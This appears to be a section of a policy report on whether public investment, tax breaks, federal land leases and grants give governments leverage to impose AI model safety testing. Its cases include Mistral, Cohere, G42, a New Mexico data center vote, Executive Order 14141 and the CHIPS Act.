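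## State-backed AI companies: does a larger public share bring more control?

The United States changed G42's conduct by controlling its supply of chips, without owning any of the company. Other governments have put money into AI companies. If public money gives governments control, a company that gets more of its capital from them should accept more conditions, including expensive ones.

### Measuring the public share

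The public share of a company's capital is the money from governments, state banks and state funds, divided by all the capital the company has raised:

public share = public money / (public money + private money)

Suppose a company raises €600 million from private investors and sells €100 million of shares to a state bank, and its government promises it a €300 million loan. Its public share is 40%. If the government has paid out only half the loan, the share is 29%.

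State funds that invest for profit are harder to classify. PSP Investments, which manages the pensions of Canada's federal employees, led a $500 million investment in the AI company Cohere in 2024. The fund is state-owned, but its job is to earn returns for pensioners, not to carry out Canada's AI policy. Some governments give companies computing time instead of money. The European Union, for example, lets start-ups use its public supercomputers for free. An estimate of public support should value that time at the price the company would have paid elsewhere, but this price is rarely public.

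A government can also supply a large share of a company's capital and get few votes. Loans carry no votes, and founders usually hold large stakes for which they paid little. An investor who puts €100 million into a company worth €2 billion after the investment gets 5% of it, even if that €100 million is half of all the money the company has raised.

### Mistral

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of large AI models. It publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for many of its models, so customers can run them on their own computers. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, and Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names four investors with public money: the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the Belgian state-owned bank Belfius, Luxembourg,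 and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the round.

Only Luxembourg's investment amount is public. The country invested €10 million in Mistral AI, according to Tageblatt's *Luxemburg investiert 10 Millionen Euro in Mistral AI* (2026), for a stake of about 0.05%.

The Scaleup Europe Fund mixes public and private money. The EU is contributing €1 billion toward a target of about €5 billion, and the fund typically invests €100 million or more in a company, according to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*. The other founding investors include a Danish state fund, a Dutch pension fund and the insurer Allianz.

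Bpifrance has invested in Mistral repeatedly. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) records that it joined the €1.7 billion round led by the chip equipment maker ASML in 2025. Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* reports that the bank kept the size of its first two investments confidential. Its budget gives some idea of how much it can invest. Bpifrance's deputy chief executive, Arnaud Caudoux, told a French parliamentary hearing that it put about €550 million into young, unprofitable technology companies in all of 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2026).

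Mistral has also borrowed about $830 million (€710 million) to equip a data center near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the lenders, lists seven banks. Two of them, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, are under public control. Gide, another law firm on the deal, gives the size of the loan's two parts but not how much each bank lent.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the public share of the €5.4 billion that Mistral raised through its last two share sales and the loan. The table, in millions of euros, leaves out Belfius because its investment is undisclosed, but even €50 million from the bank would add about one percentage point.

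| Public money | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 10 | 10 | Published amount |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | 20 | 500 | Low: the EU's fifth of a €100 million investment. High: all of a €500 million investment |
| Bpifrance's shares | 50 | 300 | A guess, limited by the bank's budget |
| Loans from the two public banks | 200 | 200 | All seven banks lent equal amounts |
| Total | 280 (5%) | 1,010 (19%) | |

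The high estimate depends heavily on whether the Scaleup Europe Fund is counted as public. Counting only the EU's fifth of a €500 million investment as public would lower the estimate from 19% to 11%.

Public investors are very unlikely to own enough of Mistral to outvote its other shareholders. Even the high estimate of €500 million would have bought the fund only about 2.4% of the company at a valuation of €21 billion. Bpifrance may own more than its recent spending implies, because it invested in 2023, when the shares were much cheaper. But the 2026 round alone raised €3 billion, mostly from other investors.

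### Companies with more public money, and with less

Humain and G42 show how high the public share can go. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in 2025 as a company it owned. In Abu Dhabi, the state and the ruling family are hard to separate. The state fund Mubadala owns part of G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

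Cohere and Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, are in the middle by public share of funding. In 2024 Canada committed up to C$240 million, about US$170 million, so that Cohere could buy computing power at a new Canadian data center. Cohere had raised roughly $1.6 billion from investors by September 2025. In March 2025 alone, investors linked to three Chinese cities promised Zhipu about 1.8 billion yuan. Zhipu raised about 8.3 billion yuan in total before its stock market listing in January 2026.

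| Company | Estimated public share from home | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Humain | Close to 100% of its shares at launch | Later loans and partners |
| G42 | Probably more than half | A full list of owners, which is private |
| Zhipu | At least 22% before its listing | Other state investors |
| Cohere | About 10% | Public pension and export funds, which could raise it to 24% |
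| Mistral | 5% to 9% from France | 1% to 9% more from Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund, and an unknown amount from Belfius |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | No known government shareholding | Contracts, tax breaks and other support |

The 24% for Cohere assumes that public funds supplied half of the $500 million round in 2024.

The US government holds no known stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, although it has bought one in the chipmaker Intel. Foreign governments, however, have invested in both developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024 and helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, alongside Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic. The amounts are mostly undisclosed, so the total foreign state share is hard to estimate. That share also doesn't measure the US government's influence,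 because foreign states' investments don't give Washington a vote in either company.

In a message to employees that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the prospect of investing in later rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power over the company. He proposed accepting their money but refusing any other demands. An investor's influence therefore depends partly on how much more money the company expects to need, as well as on the share the investor already owns.

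### The European gigafactories

The EU plans to pay for computing directly. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI gigafactories, data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Under rules the European Commission proposed that July, the EU could cover up to 17% of a gigafactory's capital cost, and participating national governments would have to contribute at least as much.

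For a €4 billion gigafactory, the EU would pay at most €680 million. If national governments matched that, the public share would be 34%, and private investors would provide the other €2.64 billion. A national government that wanted more influence could pay more than its minimum.

The public share in the gigafactories is larger than in Mistral, but it covers a building and its chips, not a company that develops models. The public funders mainly want computing time for European researchers and businesses. They could write safety rules into the terms of use, but a developer that found the rules too burdensome could train elsewhere. The rules would have more force if European developers had few alternatives, but the gigafactories are supposed to relieve that shortage.

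### What public investors asked for

Public investors in these companies have mostly asked for a domestic base, local ownership and products in the national language.

The Scaleup Europe Fund invests in companies that are based in the EU or an associated country, or intend to move there. The European Commission (2026) says the fund aims to keep the value of European innovation in Europe. Lepke, Braun and colleagues, who work for the fund's manager, EQT, give a similar reason for the investment in Mistral. They cite data showing that 82% of deals for growing EU companies from 2013 to 2023 involved a foreign lead investor, and they want founders to "keep strong European roots". They name no condition about testing models, protecting them from theft or delaying a dangerous release.

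The EU also gave up the power to add such a condition to a particular deal. It invests on the same terms as the fund's other investors, and EQT alone chooses the companies, on commercial grounds. The European Innovation Council says this separation is essential to the fund's credibility. The EU could still have put a safety requirement in the investment guidelines EQT must follow, and it could ask for one if it contributes to another fund.

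The other governments' requests follow the same pattern:

| Company | What its government obtained | Safety term made public |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | European ownership; services for Luxembourg's administration | None |
| Cohere | Use of a data center in Canada | None |
| Humain | A Saudi base and a model built for Arabic | None |
| G42 | An Emirati base and Arabic models | None from its home government |
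| Zhipu | Business ties with the cities that invested | None as a condition of the investments |

Shareholder agreements are usually private, so one could contain a safety term. But these governments proudly announced their investments and would probably have mentioned any safety commitment they had secured.

Several of these companies have made safety promises anyway. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral, Cohere, G42 and Zhipu signed voluntary commitments to publish how they would assess and manage severe risks from their most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the same text. Companies signed whether governments owned none of their shares or most of them, so the commitments are poor evidence that public ownership led any of them to sign.

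Many of the terms that governments did get also required little sacrifice from the companies. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the same parliamentary inquiry that the company turns down takeover offers because its mission is to stay independent. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) also records him saying that Mistral has American venture capital firms among its shareholders because he could not find European ones. A condition that Mistral remain European therefore matched what its founders already wanted, so it is not evidence of whether the same investors could have made the company do something it disliked.

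### What a minority stake can do

Bpifrance's managers testified under oath that a minority stake gives the bank limited control over a company. For example, large cloud companies often give start-ups free computing, which makes it expensive to switch to a competitor later. Bpifrance considers this unhealthy and warns the companies it invests in, but Caudoux testified that it cannot stop them from accepting the offers, because it is a minority investor and the companies make their own management decisions. If Bpifrance cannot stop a small start-up from accepting free computing, it would also have trouble stopping Mistral from releasing a model.

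Bpifrance has more influence when it pays in stages. Sophie Rémont, who runs the bank's grant programs, explained that research projects receive their money as they reach agreed goals. For a large chip factory project, Bpifrance paid the partner that invested and withheld the money from the one that didn't. A shareholder can't withhold its money after a funding round closes. It can only vote, refuse to join the next round, or sell.

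The French state is a junior partner in Campus IA, a planned one-gigawatt data center campus southeast of Paris. Abu Dhabi's state-backed investor MGX provides more than half of the capital. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, has a smaller stake, and Mistral has a very small one. The company they own buys land, arranges permits and grid connections, and then transfers plots to data center developers in exchange for cash or a stake in their projects.

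Thierry Sommelet, Bpifrance's representative on the board, said Bpifrance wanted to keep the headquarters in France, attract French and European developers, and secure benefits for research and education. He named no safety condition. The company has agreed to fund doctoral research at the École polytechnique, an engineering university, and Bpifrance negotiated a share of the project's financial returns for research and training. As of April 2026, no developer had signed up for the site.

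The public stake may not reserve much computing for Europeans. Sommelet told the inquiry that customers wanted three to four times the capacity the site could provide, and that most of this demand was American. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked why public money should support data centers that would mainly run American services. Caudoux replied that France could not have paid for such a campus alone and that the infrastructure would at least be on French soil. This defense is reasonable, but it also shows that the investor with the most money has the strongest position.

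The group of municipalities where the campus will be built has no reported shares in the project, but it won one of the clearer changes to it. It did not want the campus to draw on groundwater, and the developers promised not to use outside water. The developers needed a site there, so local officials had something to offer that MGX could not buy from another investor.

### When a larger share does bring leverage

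A government that provides 40% of a company's new capital may have little leverage if other investors would replace it. Suppose a company is raising €1 billion and the government offers €400 million of it. At a valuation of €4 billion, this buys 10% of the company. If the government refuses to invest, private investors will provide the €400 million, but at a valuation of €3.6 billion, which gives them 11.1%. The existing owners then lose another 1.1% of a company worth €4 billion, or about €44 million. They should accept the government's safety condition if it costs them less than €44 million, and take the private money if the condition costs more.

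If nobody would replace the €400 million of public money, the company would have to cancel part of its plans. The government could then ask for most of the profit the company expected to make from that part. The public share is 40% whether or not someone would replace the money.

Mistral's 2026 round was much closer to the first case. Samsung, ASML, Nvidia, BlackRock and many others invested, so if Luxembourg had demanded a costly test in exchange for its €10 million, Mistral could easily have done without the money. The Scaleup Europe Fund was harder to replace because it co-led the round, but it was competing with other investors for a stake in one of the few large AI developers in Europe.

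Mistral's plans could change this. Mensch wants the company to have a gigawatt of computing by 2029, which he estimates would cost about $50 billion over five years. The whole €3 billion round would pay for about 7% of that. If private investors hesitated, a European government that could guarantee loans or commit to buying computing for many years would have far more leverage than it has today.

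Mensch told the inquiry that Europe should concentrate public orders on its AI companies instead of handing out subsidies, because predictable demand would help them borrow and build sooner. Public customers already provide about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, and French ones about half of that. Luxembourg is spending €40 million on its partnership with Mistral, mainly for licenses and support, which is four times what it invested in the company's shares. Contract renewals give a customer repeated chances to ask for a safety test, whereas Luxembourg has already paid for its shares.

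### The owner's conflict of interest

Governments that supply much of a developer's capital can insist on terms and learn about the company's operations through its board. A state that owned most of a developer could replace managers who ignored a safety rule. This argument implies that governments should buy larger stakes if they want more control, and that safety terms have been absent so far only because governments have not asked for them.

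But a government that owns a developer also wants it to win. Let *B* be the public benefit of a safety condition and *K* its cost to the company. If the government owns a fraction *s* of the company, it loses *s* × *K* on its shares. It may also lose something else it values, such as technological independence or national prestige, which can be called *N*. It will impose the condition only if:

*B* > *sK* + *N*

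Full ownership gives a government the power to impose a test on a developer, but also a stronger financial reason not to. If the test costs the developer €100 million, a government with 2% of the shares loses €2 million, while one that owns the whole company loses the full amount.

For a small stake, *N* probably matters much more. France strongly wants a European alternative to American AI, and it does not need dividends from Mistral. It could want that alternative just as much if it owned no shares in the company.

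In November 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act and after Bpifrance had first invested in Mistral, France joined Germany and Italy in proposing that developers of large general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties, instead of binding rules. Electron Libre notes that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped finance Mistral and, according to Bloomberg, was a shareholder. He had also argued publicly for lighter rules. The timing fits the argument that governments protect their champions, but it doesn't show that Bpifrance's shares were the reason. The proposal failed, and the final law sets binding duties for general-purpose models, including Mistral's.

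Mensch still opposes much of this regulation. He told the inquiry that overlapping European rules discourage entrepreneurs and favor large American companies, although Mistral employs only five people on compliance. He also dismissed warnings about Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding software vulnerabilities, as fear-based marketing and testified that Mistral's models could find the same flaws. If they can, they need careful testing too. Mistral has a security and safety team, but a government that relies on its national champion for technical advice would hear mostly that company's view of the risks.

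Military customers also press AI companies for less restraint. According to the Assemblée nationale, Mensch said that Mistral, unlike some other companies, claims no say over how the armed forces use its products, because the armed forces have democratic legitimacy and a company doesn't. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. The US government made this demand without owning any of Anthropic, but a government that owned a company and appointed its managers would be harder to refuse.

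G42 and Humain are the best test of whether owners restrain AI companies, because their governments have the most power over them. The clearest outside evidence that G42 changed its conduct is that it removed Huawei equipment and accepted monitoring, both after American pressure. Humain also had to accept American security and reporting requirements to get chips. Neither home government is known to have made its company delay or limit a model for safety reasons.

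China has gained control over models without buying shares. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and many must also register their models and submit security assessments. The rules applied both to Zhipu, which has state investors, and to DeepSeek, which relied on money from its founder's hedge fund when it released its R1 model in January 2025. The rules mostly concern political content, not the risks that most Western safety tests cover. But they are good evidence that a government can make developers test and change their models by controlling market access, whatever share of the capital it provides.

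## Local bodies grant the support, national bodies test the models

Chinese regulators can make developers test their models because one national government controls access to the market. American authority is more divided. Data centers depend on county boards, state legislatures and utility commissions, which do not test AI models. CAISI does test them, but it has no permits or tax breaks to offer.

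### Who decides what

| Body | What it controls | What it can consider | What it knows about AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| County, city or township board | Zoning and local permits | Effects on land, water, traffic and neighbors | Usually only what the applicant tells it |
| Local development authority | Property tax reductions | Investment, jobs and payments to local services | Usually only what the applicant tells it |
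| State legislature | Sales tax exemptions | Almost anything the state and federal constitutions allow | Varies, but it can call experts |
| State tax or development agency | Exemption agreements and certificates | Whether the company meets the terms in the law | Little |
| State utility commission | Electricity prices and large power contracts | Costs to other customers and the reliability of the grid | Little |
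| Energy Department | Loans and leases of its land | For loans, mainly energy goals and the chance of repayment | A good deal, through its laboratories |
| CAISI | Tests of advanced models | The abilities and risks of models that developers submit | The most |

Local governments have only the powers their state gives them. In 2025, for example, Louisiana changed its laws to classify data centers as serving an "industrial purpose". Scott explains that this made them eligible for certain deals with local governments. Zoning laws generally concern a project's physical effects. The Supreme Court has held that when a government demands land or money in exchange for a building permit, the demand must be related to the project's impact and roughly proportional to it. That rule might not cover a demand to test an AI model, but a county would still need a state law that let it regulate something other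 than land use. A county has more freedom to attach conditions to a property tax reduction, because no company is entitled to one.

State legislatures face the fewest legal limits. Texas already requires companies with local tax deals to certify that they don't boycott energy companies, a condition unrelated to land or electricity.

The division is less complete in the federal government. The Energy Department leases land and makes loans, and NNSA, its nuclear weapons agency, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. The Commerce Department controls chip exports and houses CAISI, which tests models. Either department could ask its own experts to write a safety condition, while states and localities would have to get that expertise elsewhere.

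### A $165 billion vote in New Mexico

In September 2025, Doña Ana County, New Mexico, voted on tax breaks for Project Jupiter, a data center campus that BorderPlex Digital and STACK Infrastructure wanted to build near the Mexican border. The county would issue up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds. In this kind of deal, a local government nominally owns the property and leases it to the companies, which then owe no property tax on it. The exemption would last 30 years.

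County staff had negotiated for months under nondisclosure agreements, the first of which took effect in May. The agreements did not bind the five elected commissioners, but staff withheld confidential information from them because anything they learned was likely to become public. Several commissioners heard no specifics until mid-August. They received the draft contracts on the same day as the public, four days before the vote, and some drafts had blank pages. State legislator Micaela Lara Cadena complained that people had known about the proposal for less than a month (Michigan Public, 2026).

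The commissioners approved the deal by four votes to one. The developers had not publicly named the company that would use the campus, although a local news organization had identified Oracle as the most likely tenant. A week later, Deceleration reported that the users would be OpenAI and Oracle. Pitcock (2026) confirmed in *Oracle Advances American AI Innovation and Local Economic Prosperity in New Mexico* that Oracle was the tenant.

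The county had asked for a lot, but none of the companies' promises concerned AI models. The companies promised $12 million a year in place of property tax, $50 million for water and sewage systems, and $1.5 million for a Boys and Girls Club. They also agreed to limit their water use and said they intended to hire 750 full-time workers.

Naming OpenAI earlier would probably not have changed that, because county officials would have struggled to write a rule about model evaluations. Their main worry was water, and they disagreed about what even that condition covered. Nearly three months after the vote, an assistant county manager said the limit of 20,000 gallons a day did not cover the project's power plants, while two commissioners who had voted for the deal insisted that it did.

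But the commissioners could hardly require a developer to test its models for safety when secrecy kept them from knowing which developer would use the campus. They also had no time to consult anyone, because the county attorney warned that delaying the vote would amount to rejecting the project.

Lawmakers in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois have proposed banning nondisclosure agreements in economic development deals, but none of the bills had passed when the AI Now Institute compiled its list.

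The county's treatment of air pollution is a better model for a safety condition than its treatment of water. The leases require the companies to get any air permits they need from the state, so the county did not set its own pollution limits. The state was still considering one permit in late October 2026, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026). A county could similarly make a tax break depend on an AI safety test carried out by a more expert body. However, state law requires the air permit anyway, while developers submit their models to CAISI voluntarily.

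### What local voters can stop

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored limits in 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 17 full or partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Wilmington, Ohio, they rejected four measures that would have rezoned residential land for data centers. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding.

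Voters' concerns were mostly local. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about utility bills, water use and air pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. Opponents are more likely to organize a vote where they expect to win, so the results probably exaggerate how hostile the average town is.

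Two of the Ohio measures attach conditions to development. In Perry, hyperscale developers that want certain tax incentives will have to give the community financial guarantees. In Grove City, a project that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day will have to win voters' approval and meet community-impact standards. A frontier data center would easily exceed the power threshold, so Grove City's voters could reject one for any reason, including a dislike of AI.

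A local refusal can cost a developer far more than losing a tax exemption would. By the earlier estimate, a six-month delay to an 800-megawatt campus would cost up to $5.2 billion. Local governments therefore have some of the strongest leverage over data centers, but they have little reason to use it on model testing. If a safety condition were worth $5 billion to the American public, or about $15 a person, the residents of a township of 2,277 people would together gain around $33,000, much less than they would gain from a new fire station.

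In Saline Township, Michigan (population 2,277), the board refused to rezone farmland for a data center campus. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, accusing the township of "exclusionary zoning". The township settled in October 2025, letting the project proceed in return for $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund (Planet Detroit, 2025).

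The settlement also required the township to approve a property tax abatement, according to Michigan Public (2026). Oracle had initially asked for a 50% reduction over 12 years. Local governments can normally bargain over a tax abatement, but Saline Township had already promised not to refuse this one.

Oracle will operate the Saline Township campus for OpenAI, according to Pitcock (2025) in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan*. Residents knew that OpenAI would use it. At a township meeting after the board had approved the settlement, one resident criticized the character of OpenAI's chief executive, the water agreement and rising electricity costs, according to The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center*.

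The state's utility commission still had to approve the power contracts for the 1.4-gigawatt campus, and did so unanimously in December 2025. Its chair said the contracts would bring "a net financial benefit" to the utility's other customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle, OpenAI Approved to Power Michigan Data Center* (2025). The commission's job does not include deciding whether OpenAI's models are safe.

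In many places, local officials never get to negotiate. AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* explains that data centers are often allowed "by right", so a project is approved automatically if it meets the zoning rules. The institute recommends requiring individual permits instead, so local governments can set conditions.

### Tying a tax exemption to an AI law

A state legislature could connect the two levels by offering its sales tax exemption only if the developer using a data center complies with a frontier AI law or has a testing agreement with CAISI. No state bill is known to do this. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) reviewed 473 state and federal data center bills and found that concern about AI itself was "almost entirely absent" from the state bills, although it motivates some activists who oppose data centers.

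When states do attach conditions, the conditions tend to concern electricity and local impact. Inside Climate News reported in *Virginia House Passes Data Center Tax Exemption, With Conditions* that a legislator who wanted conditions on the state's $1.9 billion exemption asked what data centers would "do in return". He meant what they would do for the grid and local communities.

Critics of the AI industry have similar priorities. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes conditions on wages, renewable energy, water reporting, share buybacks and executive pay, but none on model testing.

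Congress has come closer to linking public support with model testing. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced one bill that would give the government access to frontier models before release and another that would put conditions on a data center tax break. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the second bill would deny bonus depreciation, worth about $170 million on a $10 billion campus, to AI data centers without a green-building certificate. No state has tried to tie support to model testing. Warner's bill would have done so at the federal level if it had required a model-testing agreement instead of the certificate. The law firm thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended.

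Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on AI data centers that would last until Congress passed AI safety and labor laws. Their bill links construction to safety, but it would put the pressure on Congress, since a company could not get its own project approved by behaving well.

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They are not equally well placed to attach those laws to a tax break:

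| State | Frontier AI law | Sales tax exemption for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | None |
| New York | RAISE Act | By right, so the state can't refuse it to a particular company |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Through agreements with individual companies |

Illinois therefore has the most obvious opportunity. Georgia or Virginia could also require compliance with California's law or copy its requirements, since the large developers already have to follow that law.

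California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a state made a $320 million exemption depend on compliance, a developer receiving it would have much more to lose by breaking the law.

The condition would place almost no burden on a law-abiding developer, so even a state with little leverage could impose it, but it would change little. A condition requiring a testing agreement with CAISI would be a greater burden for a developer that did not already have one.

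### Proof, capacity and tenants

A state agency that checks investment and job numbers could not judge a safety test, but it could check a document. Warner's bill takes this approach to green buildings. A separate organization would certify the building, so the tax authorities would not have to inspect its insulation. A bill in Colorado proposed something similar for electricity. A new state authority would have required verification from a data center's utility before granting the tax break, according to Sentinel Colorado.

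An agency could fairly easily confirm that a developer had published a safety framework or signed an agreement with CAISI, but checking whether the developer had followed either one would be harder. If the state waited for a court to find a violation of SB 53, the developer might keep the exemption for years. The state could instead require the developer to certify compliance every year and reclaim the tax if the certificate proved false.

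CAISI's capacity is a bigger problem. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to make CAISI testing mandatory before a release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to test every release on time.

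The number of testing teams CAISI would need is roughly:

teams = models per year × weeks per test / 52

Suppose five developers each released a frontier model every two months, or 30 a year in total, and each test took a team four weeks. CAISI would need at least 2.3 teams to test them all. With only one, it could test 13. Even three teams could fall behind if several developers released models in the same week, as competitors often do.

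More staff would not be enough to test for every danger. Khan points out that no agreed methods exist for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The government also lacks some of the model access, methods and talent it would need. CAISI could test for some dangerous abilities today, but a certificate could give a state false confidence about those it can't test for.

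If a state required a completed test, a cooperative developer could lose its tax break because of a backlog at CAISI, and the state would probably then waive the rule. A safer rule would require the developer to give CAISI access to each model by a certain date, because the developer controls whether it meets that deadline. CAISI would still have to confirm that it had received the model, and a state cannot order a federal agency to do so.

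The developer may also be only a customer of the tenant, as OpenAI is of Oracle in Saline Township. Oracle could prove what it had spent on servers, but only OpenAI could prove that it had submitted a model for testing. The state would need a flow-down clause to get that proof, and it would have to know that OpenAI was the customer before writing one.

Better disclosure could help. The AI Now Institute wants every data center project that gets federal support to name its end users and their ultimate parent companies before it opens and every year afterward. Annual updates matter because customers can change, as they did for Crusoe's planned expansion in Abilene. Warner's tax bill would also void confidentiality agreements that prevent large data centers from making required disclosures, but those disclosures mainly cover energy, water and land use.

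### Federal pressure on states with AI laws

A state that tied its exemption to AI safety might lose federal money. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed sending federal AI funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations". Workforce Bulletin, a law firm's blog, concluded that the financial support promised in that month's order on data center permits would probably go to states with the least restrictive laws.

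President Trump made this policy more specific in a December 2025 executive order. It directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider whether to put similar conditions on their discretionary grants. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

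The policy has not stopped states from regulating frontier AI. California enacted SB 53 two months after the Action Plan, and New York and Illinois followed. Congress has not overridden these laws.

It is unclear whether any state has lost data center support because of its AI law. The Energy Department's largest loans in 2026 went to utilities in Georgia, Alabama and Texas, states without frontier AI laws. That fits the policy but is weak evidence, because these states are also building many power plants and data centers. The administration's legal power to withhold money is also uncertain. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency generally can't add a condition to a grant without its authorization.

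Even a small risk of losing federal money could deter a state from setting a safety condition. Suppose Georgia considered a condition worth $5 billion to the whole country. Georgians are about 3% of the population, so their share of the benefit would be roughly $160 million. If the condition created a 10% chance of losing federal loans worth $3 billion to the state's electricity customers, the expected cost would be $300 million. Georgia would do better to leave the condition out, although the country would gain from it.

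OpenAI's proposal would also have Congress override state frontier AI laws with a federal framework. Khan warns that doing this before CAISI's standards and methods were ready would remove the state laws before the federal system worked. A tax exemption that required compliance with SB 53 might then require nothing.

A condition based on a CAISI agreement would be less vulnerable, because the administration would find it awkward to call a state's rule burdensome if the rule only required developers to cooperate with the federal government's own testing program. The administration could still object that the program is supposed to be voluntary.

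## What conditions governments have attached, and what they achieved

Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), would have made a testing agreement a condition of federal support. President Biden signed it on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. The order is the closest precedent for trading support for changes in how developers handle their models, but the government never offered anyone the deal.

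### Federal land in return for model testing

The order directed the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites where a company could build a data center capable of training a frontier model. The winning companies could own what they built. Agencies aimed to approve construction by the end of 2025, so that the data centers could run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

Section 4(h) listed terms for the leases. The ones about AI models would have required companies to:

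- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to help it evaluate models developed, run or stored at the site (item v)
- take part in recurring assessments of what models developed there meant for national security (item vii)
- follow government standards for protecting the models from theft (item iv)
- report who had invested in the data center or its models, and keep out investors that the departments considered a security risk (item vi)

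None of these terms set a standard that a model had to meet or let the government delay a release. A company would mainly have given up staff time and some secrecy.

It would also have gained little money. Companies had to pay fair market value for the land, along with the cost of environmental reviews, new transmission lines and eventually removing the data center. The subsidy was therefore worth close to nothing, and the government was offering time instead. By the earlier estimate, opening a one-gigawatt data center a month sooner is worth up to $1.1 billion. But the law firm Gibson Dunn warned in *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) that the order did nothing to speed up the many state and local permits for power lines, so the head start might have been short.

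The most expensive term was probably a clean power requirement unrelated to AI safety. By the time a data center opened, its owner needed enough new clean power to match its electricity use hour by hour. A gas plant would have counted only if it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide. SB Energy's later plan for Portsmouth relies on at least 9.2 gigawatts of gas, so under this term it would have needed large-scale carbon capture or a different source of power.

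The program fell behind schedule. The departments were supposed to invite proposals by March 31, 2025, and choose winners by June 30. In April the Energy Department published its list of 16 possible sites, but asked companies for information instead of proposals. President Trump revoked the order on July 23, before either department had chosen a winner.

No company accepted or refused the testing agreement, so the order is not evidence about how much leverage federal land provides. Even a completed lease might not have settled the question, because the company might already have agreed to testing without getting any land. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and other labs joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. A refusal would also have been hard to interpret, since the clean power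 requirement would have been as likely a reason as the testing.

The lease would still have been harder to leave than a voluntary agreement, which a developer can quit at any time. But the order put this obligation on whoever owned or operated the data center. At Portsmouth that could have meant SB Energy, which has no models to test. To bind OpenAI, the departments would have needed a clause passing the obligation on to it, and the order did not require one.

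### What chipmakers accepted for their grants

The CHIPS Act of 2022 is a better test, because companies did sign agreements under it. The law gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. Commerce negotiated each grant separately and paid it out as the company reached construction and production milestones.

| Company | Grant | Planned investment | Grant as a share |
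|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | About $90 billion | 9% |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | $65 billion | 10% |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | $37 billion | 13% |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | $18 billion | 9% |

The companies could also claim a tax credit for 25% of their qualifying investment, so public support could cover about a third of a factory's cost. A state sales tax exemption covers roughly 4% to 7% of a data center's cost.

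In return, chipmakers accepted limits on what they did elsewhere. For ten years after getting a grant, a company may not expand its advanced chip production in China by more than 5%, and it must avoid joint research on sensitive technology with certain Chinese organizations. Commerce can take back the whole grant if the company breaks these rules. These limits are a useful precedent for a company-wide safety condition, since a grant for a factory in Texas restricts what Samsung does at its factory in Xi'an.

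Congress attached a similar rule to the tax credit for chip factories. Any company that builds a qualifying factory can claim the credit without negotiating, but the tax authorities can recover it if the company significantly expands chip production in China within ten years. Congress could attach a similar condition to bonus depreciation on AI servers.

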